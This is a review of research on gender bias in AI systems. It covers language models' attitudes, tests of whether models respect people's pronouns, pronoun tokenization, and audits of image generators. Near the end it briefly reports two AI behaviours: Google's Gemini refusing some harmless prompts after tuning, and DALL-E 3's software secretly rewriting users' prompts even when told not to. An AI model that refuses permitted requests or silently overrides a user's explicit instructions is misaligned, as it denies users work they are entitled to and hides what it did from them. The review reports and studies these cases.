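| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 4.79 | 5.06 |

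Mistral often attributed masculine sentences to girls. Gemini and DeepSeek almost never did, although they attributed many feminine sentences to boys. With equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences, the indexes imply that Mistral attributed about 62% of all sentences to girls, compared with 35% for Gemini, if each nonbinary writer counts as half a girl.

A model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other. GPT-5.5 treated the two kinds of sentence almost equally in the first task, but in the second it strongly rejected abusing a woman and accepted abusing a man. DeepSeek skewed towards boys in the first task and showed no gender difference in the second, because it strongly agreed with every kind of violence. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none showed the opposite.

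That asymmetry resembles human behaviour in earlier experiments that the study cites, in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. Models may have learned this from human writing, though the study could not test this. The study also used only one wording of the dilemma, in one language. Fifty answers to the same question give a precise estimate of how a model responds to it, but do not show whether the model would respond similarly to a different question.

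### More women, same stereotypes

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* how models can prefer female applicants and still write stereotyped stories. They asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, including the main character's full name, and repeated each request 75 times. A program inferred gender from the names, with 98.8% accuracy on a sample the team checked.

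Women were typically between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. All ten models produced fewer men than US workforce statistics would predict. But when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of women, the order still followed the stereotypes. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

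τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

where each pair consists of two occupations. The result is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. For Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 when compared with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, which means that about 86% of the pairs were in the same order. It was 0.62 when compared with workforce statistics. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the workforce.

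A general preference for women can leave such a ranking unchanged. Suppose the second column gives the initial share of women among a model's characters, and further training multiplies the odds of a female character (the number of women for each man) by eight.

| Occupation | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 99% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 84% |
| Plumber | 5% | 30% |

Women now make up a larger share of workers in all three jobs, and most lawyers are women, but nurses still have the highest share of women and plumbers the lowest. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that training works in exactly this way.

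The results also depend on the task. A model scoring a résumé evaluates an applicant whose name is given, while a model writing a story has to choose the character's gender. The same model could score a female plumber slightly above an equally qualified man and still make most of the plumbers in its stories men.

Results can differ even between two kinds of story. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o wrote mostly about women, but in Finkley and colleagues' experiment, it made fewer than 4% of the animals female. The first prompt required a full name, which usually implies a gender, while the second allowed the model to call an animal "it". The prompts about jobs may also resemble the cases that developers tried to correct.

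Favourable treatment can follow a stereotype. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a study of recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5, which used more words about independence and achievement for men and more words about warmth and getting along with others for women. Such praise can make a woman sound less suited to leading a team. Similarly, model output that excuses a woman's misconduct because she must have been upset spares her some blame but portrays her as less responsible for her actions.

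### Answer formats, artificial tasks and causes

The answer format can change how biased a model appears. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on 360 questions from the BBQ benchmark. They asked each question in several multiple-choice versions, as statements to rate on scales of two to ten points, and as questions with a free answer. They also tested the models on 158 survey questions about gender.

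In one BBQ question, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy fears that he will fail. Asked who is bad at maths, Llama 3.1 8B chose "the girl" from a list but answered "neither of them" in its own words. Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from the list and strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, but answered "the boy" in its own words. Across the questions, the answer format substantially changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed the ranking of the models.

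The way BBQ calculates bias helps to explain this. Some questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". For these, the score is

s = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with 12 stereotypes, 8 opposites and 80 "unknowns". Its score is 0.04. If a new format makes it name someone every time, with the same 3-to-2 ratio of stereotypes to opposites, the score rises to 0.20. The score rises because the model no longer answers "unknown", even though its preference between women and men is the same. Scales have no exact equivalent of "unknown", so the researchers counted answers near the midpoint as "unknown".

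Details that have nothing to do with gender can have a larger effect than gender itself. *Fragile preferences* asked models to choose between two job candidates. When a woman and a man competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favoured position on the list 92.8% of the time. An experiment that always listed the woman in the same position could therefore show a large apparent bias for or against women that was caused by the order. Researchers can cancel out the effect of order by showing each pair both ways, but an employer who uses the model may not.

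Many prompts also ask for something that few users would want. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed signs of gender from 958 French patient records and asked nine models to guess whether each patient was female or male. Most models linked manual workers with men, and several linked homemakers with women. People given the same task made similar associations, although four of the nine mostly stayed neutral. The experiment reveals stereotypes but does not show how often they would affect a diagnosis, because a doctor normally knows the patient's gender. Kazemi and colleagues cite research that found no correlation in English between scores on artificial bias tests and bias in more realistic writing tasks.

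Prompt experiments also cannot show which part of training caused a result. Chen and colleagues suspect post-training, because GPT-2 XL, which was released before post-training was common, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and was trained on different data. Gaebler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that post-training also caused the preference for women in hiring. Thaler and colleagues found that women appeared more often in an OLMo model's output after post-training, which fits this explanation, although their prompts changed between stages.

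One comparison in the country study suggests that the choice of training text affects how models portray women and men. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose media shifted towards women. It shares its architecture with N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model that shifted strongly towards men, but its developers had trained it further on conversations in which most of the users were pregnant women and new mothers. The two models also differ in language and in other training data, so these conversations may not explain the difference. A firmer test would train two copies of the same model and include the conversations for only one.

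## Tests of whether language models respect a person's pronouns

Tests of misgendering tell a model a person's pronouns and check whether it uses them. The stated pronouns are the right answer, so researchers do not have to choose a reference point.

### From a declared pronoun to a score

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested 19 language models on short texts with a missing pronoun. One text declares that Aamari's pronouns are xe, xem, xyr, xyrs and xemself, which work like "she", "her", "her", "hers" and "herself". It then describes Aamari as very stoic and ends with "[PRONOUN] rarely showed any emotion", where the right answer is "Xe".

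To find the model's answer, a program fills the gap with the matching form from each of 11 pronoun sets: "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. It then calculates the model's loss for each version, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely. The answer is

p̂ = arg min L(p)

which means the pronoun *p* whose version has the lowest loss *L*. Suppose the loss is 3.2 with "He", 3.5 with "They", 3.9 with "Xe" and higher with all the others. The model's answer is then "He", and the item counts as misgendering. These losses are invented, but GPT-J, a model from 2021, did answer "He". In four similar items about Aamari, it answered "her", "their" and "his", and got only "xemself" right.

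The full test has 3.8 million items, which combine 50 sentences with 500 first names and several ways of declaring pronouns. Average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Picking one of the 11 pronoun sets at random would be right about 9% of the time, so the models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. Accuracy for "they" varied widely between models. For example, the smallest version of OPT scored 21.2% and the largest 94.2%.

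First names also affected the answers. When the declared pronoun was "he", the models got it right for 92.1% of items with a man's name but only 34.7% of those with a woman's name. For "she", accuracy was 91.4% with women's names and 44.2% with men's. Models could therefore misgender a trans woman who keeps a name usually given to boys, even though "she" is one of the most common words in English.

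Hossain and colleagues attribute the low scores for neopronouns partly to scarce training data. In the C4 corpus, masculine pronouns are about 220 times as common as the "xe" set. Even this comparison overstates how common neopronouns are, because many of the matches are not pronouns. For example, the neopronoun "co" is also an abbreviation for Colorado.

Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns from 16.5% to 64.7% but lowered its accuracy on "they" from 92.5% to 80.7%.

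### Open-ended text and gender disclosure

Most people use chatbots to write text rather than to fill in missing words, so *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) introduced TANGO, a set of prompts based on sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki. A typical prompt introduces Casey, an American actor, and refers to Casey as "they". The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches the one in the prompt.

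The team also had crowd workers judge 1,200 continuations. Many workers did not know neopronouns well, and a short lesson cut their error rate on these pronouns from 45% to 17%. The table shows how often each model kept to the right pronoun. The figures for the first three models come from human judgements.

| Model | He or she | They | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
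| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's score for neopronouns is misleading because the model often just repeated the prompt. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it also used a wider range of pronoun forms.

The three older models kept to "they" more often when the prompt described someone, as in "the cellist in my orchestra", than when it gave a name. In one model, the rate rose from 22% with a name to 67% with a description. English speakers have long used "they" for strangers, and the models seem to have learned this use better than "they" as the pronoun of a particular person. They are therefore more likely to misgender someone who uses "they" when the text gives that person's name.

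A second part of TANGO tests how models respond when a text discloses someone's gender. Models continue prompts such as "[name] is genderfluid and", and the Perspective classifier rates the continuations for toxicity. It flagged 16% of continuations about genderfluid people and 11% about genderqueer people. The rate was 3% for both nonbinary and transgender people, slightly below the 4% for women but above the 0.5% for men.

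Almost 99% of the references to genitals appeared in text about trans and gender-diverse people, partly because seven of the nine groups compared were trans or gender-diverse. Perspective can also misjudge text, so transgender members of the team read 20 flagged continuations about transgender people and agreed that 19 were toxic. This suggests that few of the flagged continuations about transgender people were false alarms, but it does not show how much toxic text the classifier missed.

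### How a rare pronoun breaks into fragments

Scarce data can also harm a model before its training begins. A language model reads text as tokens, which many developers choose with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text into one token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. "H" and "e" soon become "he", and "he" and "r" become "her", but "xem" is so rare that its parts may never merge.

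*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) showed the result for Pythia, a family of open models. The paper's spellings of the "xe" pronouns differ slightly from those in MISGENDERED.

| Pronoun | Subject | Object | Possessive | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | her | her | her + self |
| xe | xe | x + em | x + ir | x + ir + self |
| fae | f + ae | fa + er | fa + er | fa + ers + elf |

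Across all their grammatical forms, "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens, and nine sets of neopronouns average 1.87. A fragment such as "em" also appears inside unrelated words, so the model learns about it mostly from those words. It has to learn from a few examples that "x" followed by "em" is a pronoun used where "her" would go.

Two tests check whether a model uses pronouns grammatically. One checks whether it picks the right form, such as "she went" instead of "hers went". The other adds a word such as "the" or "these" before the pronoun and checks whether the model prefers this ungrammatical version. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, chose the wrong form of the neopronoun "xe" in 79% of cases, compared with 8% for "he". It also preferred the version with the extra word before "xe" 85% of the time, as if "xe" were a noun. The TANGO study found the same mistake in generated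 text, where "fae" followed "the" or "a" in 43% of its uses as a subject.

Models that made more of these errors for a pronoun also more often misgendered the people who use it. The correlations between accuracy and error rate ranged from −0.45 to −0.63. But a pronoun's rarity could cause both problems, so the team ran an experiment. They gave each form of "xe" its own token and trained the small model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced 10% of the gendered pronouns with forms of "xe". They trained a second copy on the same biographies but left the forms of "xe" split into their original fragments.

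| 70-million-parameter model | Correct use of "xe" | Wrong form | Extra word before "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Trained with fragments | 14.5% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Trained with whole pronouns | 37.8% | 56.9% | 27.0% |

Both copies were trained on the same text, so this is good evidence that fragmentation itself contributes to misgendering. Keeping the pronouns as whole tokens mostly stopped the model from treating "xe" as a noun, but hardly helped it choose between "xe" and "xem".

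Accuracy rose further, to 53.6%, when the team updated only the lists of numbers that represent tokens, but accuracy with "he" fell from 96.8% to 85.0% in that version. The best result for "xe" in the small model, 58.4%, required biographies in which half the pronouns were neopronouns, a far higher share than any natural collection of text would contain. The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how much fragmentation matters in today's much larger systems.

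### Scores of newer models

In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the gap-filling test in July 2025 with five newer models. The table shows accuracy when the prompt included no solved examples. The first column is the average of the study's results for two binary pronoun sets, and the last is the average for eight neopronoun sets.

| Model | He and she | They | Neopronouns |
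|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.2% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9% | 94.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.4% | 24.0% | 30.7% |

The old gap had disappeared for GPT-4o and Claude, which were slightly more accurate with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". If these models also split rare pronouns into fragments, they had learned to put the fragments back together. The two Qwen models were still clearly less accurate with neopronouns.

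DeepSeek's low scores, by contrast, probably came from misinterpreting what kind of answer the test required. Without solved examples in the prompt, it failed on "he" four times out of five. With them, it scored about 81% on "he" and "she" and 89% on neopronouns. Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek learned from less English text, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures on "he" by a model that writes fluent English.

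High scores could also partly reflect the presence of the test, which has been public since 2023, in the models' training data. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) excluded closed models because outsiders cannot check whether they were trained on the test items. Newer models have since replaced all five in the table.

Tang and colleagues added a reverse task, in which the model reads a sentence with a name and a pronoun and decides whether the person is male, female or nonbinary. When a woman's name appeared with "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2% of the time and Claude 41.7%. The researchers counted every other answer as wrong and required "nonbinary" for every neopronoun. But pronouns do not reliably indicate gender, so other answers may be reasonable when a woman's name appears with "he". The task measures how strictly a model infers gender from pronouns, not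 whether it respects a person's pronouns.

These comparisons cannot show whether post-training caused the progress since GPT-2, because the newer models also differ in size and data. Subramonian and colleagues call for tests of whether safety training discourages misgendering. They cite *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024), a study of gender-exclusive harms that persist in models after alignment training.

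### Adding a gender that the text does not give

Messages and emails rarely begin with a list of pronouns. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) contains 640 short everyday texts of this kind, collected from 100 English speakers in Ireland, India and the United States. Each text is about one person, identified by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs." or a family term such as "husband", and refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

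In April 2025, the team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text in a journalistic style and again as humour. A rewrite could keep the original pronoun, switch to neutral wording or avoid pronouns. It failed if it changed the person's gender or introduced a gendered pronoun that was not in the original. Another model checked the rewrites, and people reviewed its decisions.

When the original used "he" or "she", fewer than 5% of the rewrites misgendered the person. When it used "they" or no pronoun, both models often added a gender, especially if the text used a title or family term for the person. The additions followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For people whose name or job suggested no gender, the models used "he" more often than "she".

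One text uses "they" throughout for a Mrs. Thompson, who has the next day's plans sorted. In its version, GPT-4o writes that "she has meticulously managed all details", but keeps "they" inside a quotation from a colleague. A reader could defend the change, since "Mrs." normally refers to a woman. But if Mrs. Thompson uses "they", the model has misgendered someone whose pronoun was given in the text. The benchmark does not distinguish between "they" as a person's stated pronoun and "they" as a way to leave gender open, so its rate of added gender cannot be used to measure how often models misgender nonbinary people.

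Other mistakes came from assumptions about couples. When a writer described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", making Eli a woman. When someone about to marry Kelsey wrote a message calling Kelsey "my wife", Gemini's rewrite described the writer as "an honest man".

The models also sometimes replaced "he" with "they", as in a text about a male florist. The team did not count this as misgendering, but noticed that it happened only when the person's gender went against the job's stereotype or the job had no gender stereotype. Neutral wording can therefore hide people who contradict a stereotype, much as it removed female animals from the stories in Finkley and colleagues' experiment.

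ProText has no neopronouns because none of its writers used them. Its results still show that a model can score 98% on "they" when the pronoun is explicitly declared but drop it when it appears in an ordinary email.

### When two tests of the same model disagree

Subramonian and colleagues examined whether the choice of test affects the result. They converted MISGENDERED, TANGO and a third dataset, RUFF, so that each could test a model either by comparing the likelihood of sentences with different pronouns or by checking the first pronoun in text the model writes. They tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families on "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

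The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Two unrelated tests can agree on about four items out of five by chance. Suppose each method marks 90 of 100 answers correct, and the results are as follows.

| | Second method: correct | Second method: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First method: correct | 81 | 9 |
| First method: wrong | 9 | 1 |

The methods agree on 82 answers, yet the first result does not help to predict the second. The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for this. If *a* and *d* are the numbers of answers that both methods mark correct and wrong, and *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement, it is

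MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

In the invented example, the numerator is 81 × 1 − 9 × 9 = 0, so the coefficient is zero. The real coefficients for MISGENDERED were also close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. Mixtral 8x22B chose "xe" correctly in every gap-filling item, but with such a weak relationship, that score is poor evidence of how it would write about someone who uses "xe". For TANGO, the coefficient ranged from about 0.40 to 0.76, probably in part because the team built the gap-filling items from the models' own continuations.

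Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations and found several reasons why a program that checks only the first pronoun makes mistakes. The first pronoun may refer to someone else, or the model may use the right pronoun first and misgender the person later. A model can also avoid pronouns by repeating the name, as Llama 3.1 70B often did for people who use "xe". The program counts this as correct, although a model that does it only for some people treats people unequally.

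Some misgendering does not involve pronouns. When a prompt stated that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he", "him" and "his", some models still called Elizabeth a girl. Whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on that person, so no list of forbidden words can settle the question. The team recommends testing a model in the way people will use it, so a chatbot should be scored on conversations rather than on filling in missing words in sentences.

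### Languages other than English

English speakers can usually avoid specifying a person's gender by using "they". In many other languages, gender also affects nouns, adjectives or verbs. A Spanish speaker, for example, normally uses the masculine form for a group of ten women and one man. Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, by contrast, have no separate words for "he" and "she".

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues wrote separate instructions for 42 languages and dialects. They started from Microsoft's style guides for inclusive writing and asked ten native speakers of each language how much they agreed with the advice. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5, with 4.7 for English and 3.4 for Hebrew.

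The speakers' objections changed the instructions. German speakers disagreed about the gender asterisk, as in "Kolleg\*innen" for colleagues of any gender, which the main spelling authority does not accept. Under the final version, the model should prefer neutral nouns and use the asterisk only if the user already has. Japanese speakers pointed out that they use nouns more often than pronouns.

The team tested the instructions on meeting summaries. GPT-4o wrote 20 fictional transcripts per language that left some participants' gender unstated, and native speakers corrected them. GPT-4o then summarised each transcript with and without the instructions. In 27 of the languages, three native speakers judged the results.

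| Human judgement | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assume an unstated gender | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries that get a stated gender wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Assumptions about gender fell in 96% of the languages, but mistakes about a stated gender fell in only 54%. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the judges found slightly more mistakes with the instructions than without them. The instructions mainly directed the model to leave gender out, and a model can do that and still use the wrong form for someone whose gender has been stated.

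GPT-4o also rated the summaries, and its ratings showed improvements in all four of those languages. Its agreement with people about gender mistakes was only 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who relied on the model to check its own summaries would have missed the problem.

The study tested one model on one task and included no Bantu languages, some of which have as many as 18 noun classes. Consulting native speakers made the instructions more natural, but only 2% of the participants described themselves as nonbinary. The ratings therefore mostly reflect what other speakers find acceptable. Someone who uses a new or disputed form may want a model to use it even if most speakers of the language do not.

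## Audits of image generators

A language model can write about a surgeon without specifying a gender, but an image generator has to show a face and body that most viewers will read as a woman's or a man's. Auditors therefore run a gender-neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a surgeon", many times. A person or a classifier labels the perceived gender of each figure, and the auditors compare the share of each gender with workforce statistics or an even split.

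*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) examined pictures of 150 occupations made by Stable Diffusion and other early generators, and found that men and white people dominated them. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) cite this result and test whether later versions of Stable Diffusion improved on it.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown chose 20 occupations, ten traditionally associated with men and ten with women. They wrote five neutral prompts for each occupation and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of four versions, for a total of 8,000 pictures. DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, labelled every figure as a man or a woman.

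Men made up 76.4% of the figures overall and 57.6% even in the ten occupations associated with women. Women's share of the US workforce in these occupations averages about 50% when all 20 count equally, so the overall result is about as far from workforce statistics as from equal shares.

For single occupations, the two standards can give very different results. Gupta and Brown calculated both:

gap = women's share of the pictures − women's share of the workforce

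stereotype score = |men's share of the pictures − 50|

Women are 92% of US hair stylists but were 31% of the hair stylists Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) generated, a gap of −61 points. The stereotype score, however, is only 19. The table shows each version's averages, from oldest to newest.

| Version | Men, all jobs | Gap, all jobs | Gap, jobs associated with women | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
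| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −41.1 | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −39.8 | 31.5 |
| XL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −45.9 | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −26.0 | 29.1 |

The shortage of women was largest in SDXL and smallest in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown note that SDXL is among the most widely used versions, so many people do not benefit from the later improvement.

That improvement was also uneven across jobs. The published averages imply that men were about 94% of the figures in male-associated jobs in version 1.5 and 95% in 3 Medium. The share of pilots shown as men rose from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions to 98% in 3 Medium. The newest version therefore added women mainly in jobs where people already expect them, such as teaching and social work, which is why its stereotype score is no better than version 1.5's.

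Image generators can underrepresent women even in a field with nearly equal numbers of women and men. Women are 48% of US workers in the life, physical and social sciences, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the generated pictures. The workforce category is broad, and a model might associate "scientist" mainly with physicists. However, women are about 20% of physicists, so the pictures would still underrepresent them.

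The study has several weaknesses. All four versions are old, and the team's hardware could not run Stable Diffusion 3.5 or later. One author checked DeepFace's labels on 50 pictures and agreed with 48, but a random sample of that size would contain only two or three pictures of each of the 20 occupations. The comparison with a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, used a single prompt for five occupations and 20 pictures of each. Men made up 70% of the people in those pictures, compared with about 84% for the open models, but the margin of error for most single jobs is about 20 percentage points.

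### Hospital jobs and a check on the labels

In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues tested six open models on five hospital jobs and labelled all 15,000 pictures by hand. Each prompt asked for a portrait, either with no adjective or with "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful". The table gives men's average share across the five wordings.

| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
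|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100% | 96% | 43% | 93% | 0% |
| SDXL | 97% | 93% | 82% | 63% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92% | 92% | 85% | 67% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23% | 73% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

Five of the models produced mostly pictures of men for jobs other than nursing, while FLUX.1-dev produced mostly pictures of women for every job except cardiologist. None of the 3,000 pictures of nurses showed a man, although about 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men.

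DeepFace labelled 40% of Gupta and Brown's SDXL images of nurses as men, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 images of nurses from the same model. The two teams used different prompts and image sizes, which could explain some of the difference. DeepFace may also have mislabelled women as men, and a check of 50 images could easily have missed this. Gupta and Brown's 57.6% figure for jobs associated with women is therefore less reliable than their finding that nearly all the programmers and firefighters were men.

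A second hand-labelled study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025), also found only women among SDXL's nurses. It used 50 generated pictures for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them job titles. SDXL and Stable Cascade, a related open model, produced only men as chief executives and doctors. Meta's Emu was more balanced overall, but 98% of its chief executives and 82% of its surgeons were men. By contrast, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women were 78% of its chief executives and 82% of its surgeons.

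### Commercial generators

The open models in these studies were trained on web images, and the gender skew in one such collection, LAION-400M, predicts much of the skew in Stable Diffusion's output. Outsiders cannot compare training images with output for most commercial generators, so they can only study the output.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models on the same 75 prompts in July and August 2025. A language model labeled whether each picture showed a man, and its labels matched a human's on 135 of 140 pictures. The table compares men's share of the US workforce with their share of the pictures, for all 13 models together and for two of them.

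| Type of job | US workforce | All 13 models | Amazon Nova Canvas | Runway Gen-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as male | 81.1% | 93.0% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Stereotyped as female | 17.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 4.0% |

The averages fit a general skew towards men better than they fit Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify stereotypes. Men's share of the images exceeds their share of the workforce in all three rows, and the excess is largest in jobs without a strong stereotype. In jobs stereotyped as female, the difference from the workforce was small enough to be due to chance.

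An overall average can be misleading. Men made up 46.7% of the people in Gen-4's pictures, close to half, but the model almost always followed the stereotype for each job. Nova Canvas had a similar overall share of men but much weaker stereotypes. Contreras reasonably takes this as evidence that developers can reduce the bias, though nobody outside Amazon knows how the company did it. Each model produced only one picture per prompt, so the results for single models are based on about 25 pictures per row. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, and used language models to look up the workforce statistics.

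Newer audits show that large companies' models can differ in the direction of their gender bias as well as its degree. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with the versions of two commercial models available in late January 2026. The prompts named no occupation, only "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the figures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men. Pooling the results would give 61.5% women and hide the models' opposite skews.

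| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |

In GPT Image 1.5, replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt changed the pictures from almost entirely male to mostly female. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have concluded that the model over-represents men or that it over-represents women, depending on the prompt. The software also labelled more than 95% of each model's figures as white, so the women in Gemini's pictures represent a narrow group.

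*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested Midjourney with two neutral prompts for each of 67 occupations, generating one picture per prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead.

These results may not apply to the newest products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) covers a later model than the OpenAI generators these audits tested.

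### Adjectives, grammar and poses

A single adjective in a prompt can also change the gender of the people shown. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked DALL-E 3, Midjourney and SDXL for portraits of "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person". Women appeared in 73.4% of the "person" portraits and 71.4% of the "warm person" portraits, but only 23.4% of the "competent person" portraits. Adding "competent" raised the odds of a portrait showing a man about ninefold, from 51:141 to 147:45.

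The change was most extreme in SDXL, where women appeared in 87.5% of the images of people but in none of the 64 images of competent people. The model therefore has no single default gender and can produce mostly women when asked for a person but mostly men when asked for a professional.

In the hospital study, adding "beautiful" to the prompt reduced men's share or left it unchanged in every model and job. Men made up 5% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons with "beautiful", 17% with no adjective and 67% with "corporate". Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their full results clearly support this only for FLUX.1-dev. In HiDream-I1-dev, "corporate" cut men's share of hospital directors from 72% to 25%.

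In languages with grammatical gender, the form of a job title also affects the gender of the people in generated images. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) reports that gender-neutral forms and forms with a gender star reduced stereotypes only slightly, while feminine forms produced almost only women. Neutral wording also made the images match the prompts less well. A user who wants pictures of both male and female accountants therefore cannot rely on inclusive grammar.

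Image generators can portray women and men differently even when they produce equal numbers of each. Weinmann and colleagues generated 384 portraits of women and 384 of men and measured three features that earlier research links with status. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average, compared with 10% for women's. Women tilted their heads further, by 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6, and smiled more intensely in the two models that produced smiling people. However, SDXL showed no difference in face size, and Midjourney showed none in head tilt.

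### Corrections that users do not see

DALL-E 3's bias toward depicting women likely arose because OpenAI's software rewrote every prompt before the model generated a picture. Hammad and Sowah could partly observe this because the software returned the new wording with the result. It turned "A Doctor" into a detailed request for a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they instructed the software not to change the prompt, it still rewrote it, this time as a request for a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

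An audit of an image generator that rewrites prompts measures the rewriting and the image model together, and the company can change either one without renaming the product. Hammad and Sowah cite an earlier test of DALL-E 3 at Charles Sturt University in which women were only 29.7% of the people in pictures of medical subjects. In their own test, 82% of the doctors and surgeons were women. The prompts differed, so a change by OpenAI is only one possible explanation for the difference in results. Vandewiele and colleagues avoided the risk of such changes by testing only models they could run on their own computers.

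Correcting for bias can also produce images that don't fit the user's request. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of Black men as Nazis, and after a backlash Google suspended the chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the model had also come to refuse some harmless prompts, which Google had not intended.

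A system can vary gender and ethnicity without contradicting a user who asks for "a doctor", but not one who asks for soldiers of a particular army and period. Google described its change as tuning, which may not have involved rewriting prompts, so DALL-E 3 is the clearer example of a hidden instruction. In both cases, users could not choose whether the correction applied. If the software showed the added wording and let people edit it, a teacher could ask for a mixed group of engineers and a historian could ask for a historically accurate one.

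### Pictures of trans and gender-diverse people

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) compared images generated from prompts containing terms such as "transgender woman", "nonbinary person" and "two-spirit person" with images from prompts containing "woman", "man" and "person". Some prompts were as simple as "A person", while others came from real captions, such as one about a person at a corporate event. Six annotators labelled 984 images from DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

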